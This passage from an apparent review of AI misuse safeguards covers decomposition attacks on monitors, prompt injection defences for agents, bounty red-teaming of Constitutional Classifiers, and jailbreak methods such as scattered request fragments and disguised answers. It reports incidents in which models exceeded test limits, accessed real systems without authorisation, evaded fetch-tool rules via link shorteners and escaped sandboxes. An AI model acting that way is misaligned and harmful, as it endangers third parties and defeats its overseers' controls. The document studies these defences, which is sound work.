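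Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are much more pessimistic. They assembled 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 separate pieces of code, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Even if a monitor recognises what a request supplies, it can't determine from that who will combine the answers.

To stop a task, the defender needs to block only one of its pieces. But if nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the harmless ones for that piece, she has to treat them all alike. When the attacker gets one try at each piece, the lowest success rate she can hold him to is:

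attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

Here *B* is the number of harmless requests she blocks on average, and *D* is the number she would have to block to stop every task. If each of the 365 pieces has one harmless request, *D* is 91, or about 25% of the harmless requests. If she may block only 1% of them, the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

The defender does better if she can recognise harmless users, for example because the same established accounts keep asking for the same thing. She can then let them through and block newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues studied, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. But the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two tries at each piece, and 92% of the time with 16.

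Sun and colleagues also tested ten actual policies, including versions of several published monitors. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the policies, every policy either exceeded those limits or let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% after one retry. Their adaptation of the clustering monitor blocked nothing, so it stayed within the limits.

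The two studies differ mainly in their harmless users. Brown and colleagues drew theirs from general programming and web traffic, so the requests in an attack had something in common that set them apart from the harmless ones. In Sun and colleagues' study, the harmless users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic probably falls between these two cases, and closer to the second for dual-use work.

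Sun and colleagues conclude that a better classifier cannot solve the problem, and that developers need reliable ways to link accounts or to make new ones harder to open, such as by requiring payment or identity checks. These measures are a form of withholding because they restrict access to the model. Getting another laboratory vetted is harder for an attacker than opening another free account, which takes minutes.

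### Storing conversations for 30 days

An AI provider has to store requests to compare them over time. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to store nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to their 5.2 versions, and explains that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". Automated systems check the stored text, which Anthropic then deletes unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

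Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it hard to use the models with confidential data, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Anthropic replied that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it through credentials stolen from business customers. Such theft also weakens the case for relying on vetted accounts, because the thief gets the access granted to the vetted customer.

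The 30-day rule is still the default, despite that article's headline. Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible businesses use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. It is replacing this arrangement with a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach that OpenAI is testing, a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without retaining the customer's data.

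This might work for a single customer with a monitor like Magnet, which in principle needs to keep only a list of components, not the conversations. Attacks spread over several customers are harder to handle. Brown and colleagues' monitor has to compare the text of suspicious requests from different accounts, which is difficult if each customer's data stays in its own storage.

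## Withholding tools from AI agents or checking each action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads its task and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as an email address and a message. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes another call, and so on until it writes a final answer.

Suppose the hospital pharmacist asks an agent to check the stock of botulism antitoxin and order more if it is low. In three tool calls, the agent looks up the stock and finds one vial, opens the supplier's web page, and places an order.

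The model writes a tool call token by token, just as it writes an answer, but the call does nothing until the software runs it. A filter can therefore check the whole call before it takes effect, which avoids the leakage of partial output that can occur with streamed text. The pharmacist loses little by waiting, since she can't use half an order. Calls also have a fixed format, so a simple program can enforce a rule such as "never order more than ten vials" without interpreting prose.

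The drawback is that a call may be impossible to undo once it has run. A filter that stops a dangerous explanation halfway still withholds the second half, but one that detects a fraudulent payment a second too late has not protected that money. The filter may also have to check many actions in a single call, such as fifty commands if the tool runs programs.

In the earlier sections the user was the one seeking harm, but agents also face attacks from other people. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that others wrote, and any of them can contain instructions meant for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an attacker could hide instructions on the supplier's page for the pharmacist's agent to email the patient list to a stranger.

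### Choosing the tools before reading anything

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of prompt injection, directly compared withholding tools with filtering. The researchers simulated an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. At the end of each case, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

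The paper tests the defences on GPT-4o, which is now far out of date, so the differences between defences are more informative than the absolute figures. The injected message claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to do something else first. This attack succeeded against an undefended agent 47.7% of the time in one set of the paper's results and 57.7% in another.

The tool filter in this experiment selects tools separately for each task. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model lists the tools that the task requires, and the agent can use only those. If the user wants a summary of her emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. Another defence, the detector, is a classifier that checks every tool result and aborts the task if it flags a possible injection. A third defence repeats the user's request after each tool result.

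| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% or 57.7% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 8% | 21.1% |
| Repeating the request | 27.8% | 67.3% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |

The tool filter and the detector stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent with the tool filter completed more than twice as many tasks. Part of the gap arises because the detector aborts the whole task when it raises an alarm, so an agent with even a perfect detector would complete almost none of the tasks under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the detector raised too many false alarms and significantly reduced task completion when there was no attack. They doubted that repeating the user's request, another defense, would work for long, because an attacker could inject an instruction to ignore later ones.

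The detector checked the text the agent received rather than the tool calls it made, so this experiment doesn't show whether withholding tools is better than checking each call. But it does show that withholding tools can have little downside when the developer chooses which ones to withhold for each task.

The tool filter works because most of the users' tasks only read information, while most of the attackers' goals involve sending or changing something. An attack can succeed only if:

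tools the attack needs ⊆ tools the agent kept

In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task required were also enough for the attack. In a bank, for example, an agent can use the same transfer tool to pay a bill or to send money to a thief. If the filter stopped every other attack and had no effect on these, one would expect between 8% and 10% of attacks to succeed (17% of 47.7% or of 57.7%). The actual figure was 7.5%, so the filter seems to have stopped nearly every attack it could and left the remaining cases about as exposed as before.

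### When the agent cannot know what it will need

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the tool filter also fails when the result of one call determines what the agent has to do next. The pharmacist's agent might find that the supplier has run out and has posted instructions on its website for hospitals to email a regional depot. The agent can't finish the job if it gave up its email tool at the start, but keeping every tool that might help would remove the filter's protection.

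Long sessions cause a similar problem. When a user gives an agent several tasks in a row, an attacker can use an injection in the first task to tell the agent to wait until a later task restores the tool the attacker wants.

Newer tests include more work of this kind. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark called AgentDyn, which has long tasks in shopping, programming and daily life that require the agent to change its plans. Some instructions the agent finds along the way are helpful ones from third parties, like the supplier's note about the depot. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside text would fail these tasks. The tool filter's favourable result on AgentDojo would probably not carry over to AgentDyn.

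Developers can also restrict a tool without removing it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide to the tool that lets Claude read web pages, suggests that customers worried about data theft disable the tool, cap the number of uses, or allow only listed websites. The tool already limits Claude to addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. Without that rule, a prompt injection could make the model put a secret into a new web address and send it to the attacker by opening the page. The guide warns that some risk remains. One reason is that a hostile page can supply its own addresses.

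### Keeping track of where data came from

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed in 2023 that an agent should use two models: one that plans and acts, and one that reads untrusted text but cannot act. An injection in that text then reaches only the second model. This protects the plan but not the data it uses. For example, the agent may correctly plan to email an order to a supplier, but the injected text can still change the supplier's email address.

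CaMeL, a 2025 design whose first author also led AgentDojo, addresses both problems. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a separate model extracts it.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
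4. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In the pharmacist's case, hidden text on the supplier's page cannot add a step that emails the patient list, because the planning model never reads the page. If the text changes the address for the order, the policy can reject the new address because it came from a web page. The policy could also block sending the patient list to anyone outside the hospital, even if the plan includes that step.

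Checking each action is more precise than blocking a tool, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) illustrates with email. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can permit or forbid outgoing mail. If it permits mail, an injected prompt can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow a harmless email and block one containing a confidential file. CaMeL also needs no access to the model's internals, so companies can use it with rented models.

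Since the plan is a program, it can include branches, such as "if the stock is below two, place an order". That makes it more flexible than a fixed list of tools, but the planner still has to specify each branch in advance. It can't respond to the note about the regional depot because it never receives it; the separation that blocks hostile instructions also blocks useful ones.

CaMeL's separation also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that isolating the models would not help if an attacker only wanted to change a result, for example by writing a hotel listing that gets the model to recommend that hotel. The agent then makes every tool call the user wanted but still gives bad advice.

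*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do with data. *CaMeLoT* addresses that problem by adding temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. For example, a rule might require the pharmacist's approval before any order goes out.

### Permissions that change during the task

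Progent, another system from 2025, keeps the agent's usual loop but puts a wrapper around its tools. The developer writes rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its inputs, and can specify what happens after a refusal. For the pharmacist, the rules could allow emails only to the hospital's staff and orders only from approved suppliers. Computer scientists call this approach privilege control because the rules give the agent only the privileges its task requires.

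*Progent* (2025) also addresses the problem of planning ahead. A language model can write a first set of rules from the user's request, then check after a tool call whether the result requires updating them. If the agent learns that it has to write to the depot, the model can add the depot's address to the permitted list.

That flexibility gives an attacker an opening, because if what an agent reads can widen its permissions, whoever wrote the page can use it to widen them too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that when a tool result contains a hostile prompt, the update may loosen the restrictions by mistake. For example, the attacker's page could claim that the depot has moved to a new address. A developer can avoid this by freezing the rules at the start, but then has the same difficulty as with the tool filter.

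The same paper notes that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, even though Progent includes tools that look for errors. Progent also controls only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that aims to change the text of the agent's answer.

A trained guard model can judge tool calls that no rule anticipated. In its tests on agents, *StepGuard* places such a model in front of each tool call and measures how many attacks succeed and how many of the users' tasks the agent still completes. Checking each call this way is the closest equivalent to filtering output as it is generated. However, the model can misjudge a call, and a long task gives it many chances to do so.

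Results in all such tests depend heavily on the choice of attack. In AgentDojo, a bare note of the attacker's goal headed "TODO" succeeded in 3.7% of cases, while the message that posed as the user succeeded in 57.7%. A defence that stops one wording may fail against the next. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore uses a language model to improve the injected text over repeated rounds, and tests ten defences against both the improved text and AgentDojo's fixed message. It also measures how many tasks fail because of each defence when nobody is attacking, which AgentDojo's results under attack cannot show.

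### Agents on the live internet

The emails and bank accounts in these experiments were simulated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity tests acted on real systems, and injected messages were not the cause.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. The models were meant to be in a sealed test environment run by another company, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real website.

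A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise where the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The testers in all these incidents had switched off Claude's cybersecurity safeguards to measure its full ability.

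Anthropic's first response combined withholding with checking. It made a sealed environment without internet access the default for cybersecurity tests and asked outside testers to do the same. It also built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment. When the classifier flags a call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company admitted it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. For tests that needed the internet, it planned to work out with the testers whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds.

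In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that led to the decision. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass its fetch tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the summer's incidents.

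OpenAI applied its restriction at a different stage, announcing in October that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) links the change to a series of incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the policy alongside the company's other controls.

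### What the developers gave up

The suspension makes an accident during testing less likely, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing its models on the live web, where many of its customers use them. The four behaviours were discovered because Claude was working on real websites, and a simulated website may not elicit the same behaviour. Customers may therefore be the first to discover the next such behaviour.

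OpenAI had to build a substitute for the real web. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". Such a world is unlikely to be as varied as the real web, and it goes out of date unless someone maintains it.

OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew web access in settings where the models are less restrained than the products they sell, but did not withdraw it from their customers' agents. OpenAI points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and Anthropic's testers often work with safeguards reduced. Anthropic also argued in September that the behaviour in the summer's incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that checking each tool call fails in a finished product.

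These cases suggest why the companies did not want to depend on such checks in research. Anthropic's August classifier looked for probing and escape attempts, but opening a shortened link or submitting a web form looks like ordinary browsing. Whether these actions are acceptable depends on details such as what the form is for and what limits were set elsewhere. In the link-shortening case, Claude also got around a fine-grained rule by finding an address that satisfied the fetch tool's limits.

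Even a good monitor would miss some actions over many tests, and Anthropic notes that testers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times. If a model overstepped as often as Mythos 5 did in the British exercise, about 21% of the time, it would do so in about 210 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that caught 95% of those runs (an invented figure) would still miss about ten, each of which could affect a real organisation that never agreed to take part.

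Clearer instructions might reduce the problem. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. But when Anthropic edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

A model rewarded for finishing tasks may also learn during training to evade whatever blocks it. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the meantime.

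OpenAI has published some evidence on how well finer checks work. It replayed a small set of cases in which a model used inside the company had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model connected, or tried to connect, to other employees' computing resources without a good reason. In another, it responded to a frozen session with a command that shuts down every process it has permission to stop, which would be harder to dismiss as low severity on a hospital's server.

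### Keeping a withdrawn tool withdrawn

Removing a tool does not always remove the ability it provided. An agent that has no web browser but can run programs may be able to write one that fetches web pages. To keep such an agent off the internet, the developer has to block its network connection, and the July incidents show how easily someone can leave one open.

A capable model may also get past a correctly configured block. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment during a test. When OpenAI later set its strongest models to attack its new training environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The company strengthened the defences before it resumed training.

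Both companies therefore monitor their sealed environments. OpenAI's system automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and it can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. An agent that makes one call a second could make 35 more calls in that time, so a halt order can limit the damage from an escape but cannot replace a check before each call.

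## Red-team trials of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to break its filters, to find out how well they withstand attackers who adapt. Security researchers call this kind of test red-teaming.

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use.

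### The first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The developers start from a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The developers then translate these examples, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on the results and on harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

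Including the list of allowed subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers got better at recognising the harmless requests that the researchers used to set the threshold.

The system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request, and also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier read only the answer, and after every token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Its training minimised:

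loss = λ × next-token error + sum of the harm-prediction errors at every token

The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary language-model loss, which stabilizes training. In the second term, every token has the same label as the whole answer. Early in training, the prediction at each token was the classifier's score there. The researchers then gradually replaced it with the highest score up to that token, because in deployment one high score is enough to end the answer.

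For the first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer for relevant detail, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

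None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none matched the full detail of the unprotected model's answers on more than five. One report had seemed to succeed on all ten, until Anthropic found a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

However, the filter was far too strict for a commercial product. It blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, probably more than a ban on all chemistry and biology topics would have.

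Sharma and colleagues also tested how much each classifier contributed, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training answered successfully only 16% of the time, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filter.

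Partial protection can still help if a harmful task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best red-teamer, over all his or her reports, got full detail on six of the ten questions. If an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, his chance of completing one step is:

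0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The attacker would then complete a ten-step task about 7% of the time, compared with 60% using an unprotected model. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, though real attackers often could by asking another question.

### A cheaper version and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues next built a cheaper system that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic reports on its web page about the system (2025) that this increase was not statistically significant.

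Chemists would have noticed the filter more than other users. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. Broader rules also led to more refusals. When the improved method was used with the first trial's rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of live traffic.

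In 1.17% of the jailbreak attempts, the output classifier blocked the answer, but the text a user would have seen before the block was already harmful.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

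The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses it found.

### Judging the request and the answer together

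Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful request through a longer text and having the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier evaluated the answer without the request, so it sometimes could not identify what the disguised text meant. Glukhov and colleagues had described an extreme form of this problem in a 2023 theorem.

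To fix this, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which also checks the request before the model answers. This helps against scattered fragments too, because once the model starts to answer, its response often reveals what they mean together. The researchers needed no special training method because their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

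Anthropic compared the older design with the exchange classifier in another bounty programme, which used eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

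The two filters protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute, because the older design used a smaller model to classify the answers.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which either blocks or allows them. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges at that stage.

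The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1 unit, the cascade costs:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total. Combined with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

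The drawback is that an attack the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so the researchers set the small classifier's threshold to a level that caught the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. In the bounty programme, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier.

### Training the probe

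The small classifier still had to process every exchange, so the final design replaced it with a probe. The probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

*s*(*t*) = *v* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*t*)))

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t*, taken from every layer of the model, *v* is the list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

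A probe this simple can give a high score to one harmless token by accident, so during training the researchers averaged the raw score *s* over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which gives a 20% probability of harm, whereas the single high score would give a probability above 99.9%. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

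The labels caused another problem because each one described a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same 100 harmless tokens, and only one later turns harmful. In ordinary training, the target for those tokens is 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the harmless one. The probe can't match both targets, so if the two cases are equally common, it learns to give the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though nothing in it is.

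Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the errors:

loss = sum over tokens of *w*(*t*) × error(*t*)

*w*(*t*) = e^(*s̄*(*t*)/τ) ÷ sum of e^(*s̄*/τ) over all tokens

In these formulas, *s̄* is the averaged score, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This weighting is called a softmax.

For example, a harmful exchange might have just two scores, −4 for the harmless opening and 3 for the harmful part. The opening has an error of about 4 because its target is "harmful", but its weight is only about 0.0009, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. The probe can therefore keep giving harmless openings low scores. The total loss is about 0.05, whereas a plain average of the two errors would be about 2.

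In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so training strongly corrects a confident false alarm. This suits a filter that can stop an answer after a single alarm. The weights always add up to 1, so if the probe gives every token of a harmful exchange a low score, it still learns from the highest of those scores.

Both changes reduced successful attacks, and using them together worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would matter to someone like the pharmacist.

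The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the researchers combined them. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the separate classifier checks the exchange too, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

### Comparing the four systems

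The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for all four designs. The cost column covers only the filters, with the older design set to 100.

| System | Cost of filtering | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
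| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation than the others. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. During a month-long silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of them, or 0.05% of all exchanges.

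The vulnerability rates are uncertain because each is based on few discoveries (13, two, five and one). If the final system were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were as weak as the cascade, that chance would be 48%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that the final system is no weaker than the oldest one, but they can't show that it is harder to break than the cascade.

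The older design's refusal rate of 0.073% and the first paper's figure of 0.38% describe different versions of the design, measured in different ways. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured in 5,000 sampled conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. They had chosen thresholds that allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on those with a single request. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the design with rules on all four kinds of weapon, and set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. The 0.073% is the refusal rate they measured during its first week on live traffic. The tighter limit on refusals probably explains much of the gap.

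Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The final system refused about 32% less traffic than the rebuilt version of the older design, but more than either the exchange classifier or the cascade. All these rates also depend on fairly narrow rules, whereas the biology classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 later in 2026 were broad.

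### What a bypass costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past a filter may still receive a worse answer, because the model has to follow complicated instructions while it solves the problem. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one bypass and to 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly below the model's accuracy under the first bypass. A novice who relied on the model's answers would usually be wrong without knowing it.

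Newer models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. They tried ten ways of wording each question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might. They measured the damage as:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

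By that measure, Opus 4 lost about 56% of its accuracy with one bypass and 34% with the other. In the newer study, the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding disguised requests, which weaker models often misread.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. An attacker may therefore still lose significant capability when using an agent for a long project, but loses very little when looking for facts. Zhu and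 colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

### What bounties cannot show

The bounty result for the two-stage cascade was accurate for the people who took part, but it can mislead because it didn't cover better-equipped attackers. In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade as the finished system, citing more than 560,000 red-team queries in which no attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But a footnote in the complete paper reports that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

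Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of earlier versions of the classifiers by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave the testers the classifiers' scores, internal documents and models without safeguards. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. Few criminals would have that much help, so the tests are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are likely.

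Automation is reducing the effort that skilled attacks take. Zhu and colleagues report that one automated attack got 92–100% of its exchanges past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, with almost no loss of accuracy. They used only 25 harmful prompts, but even at the lowest rate, 23 got through.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a broader comparison in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had built an automated red-teaming system and tested it against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions that people had attempted in bounties between April and September. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, so it is hard to judge how easily an outsider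 could build something similar. But "1,736 hours of red-teaming" is now weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in January, because humans did that red-teaming.

A bounty's payment and scoring rules also affect its results. In the first trial, participants earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected one, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Many of the best-scoring entries softened the question or produced very long answers that collected points, which exploited the grading rather than the filter. In the later trials, an attack that worked on five of the eight questions did not count as high-risk. The published rate divides discoveries by queries, so a participant who sends thousands of hopeless messages makes the filter look safer. Anthropic tried to limit this by excluding users whose queries the classifiers rarely refused.

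For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems' low rates more impressive, but nobody measured how much they helped.

None of these trials included a model with the dangerous knowledge removed. Anthropic or another developer could offer the same prizes for getting such a model to answer the same eight questions, and let participants paste in papers or use other tools. That would show whether 30 hours of work gets an attacker further against a filter or against a model that lacks the knowledge.

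## Delay and the text users see before a block

A company that filters a live chatbot's output can hold text until the filter has checked it, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and risk having to remove it after the user has seen it. Cloud providers mostly leave this decision to the businesses that build products on their models.

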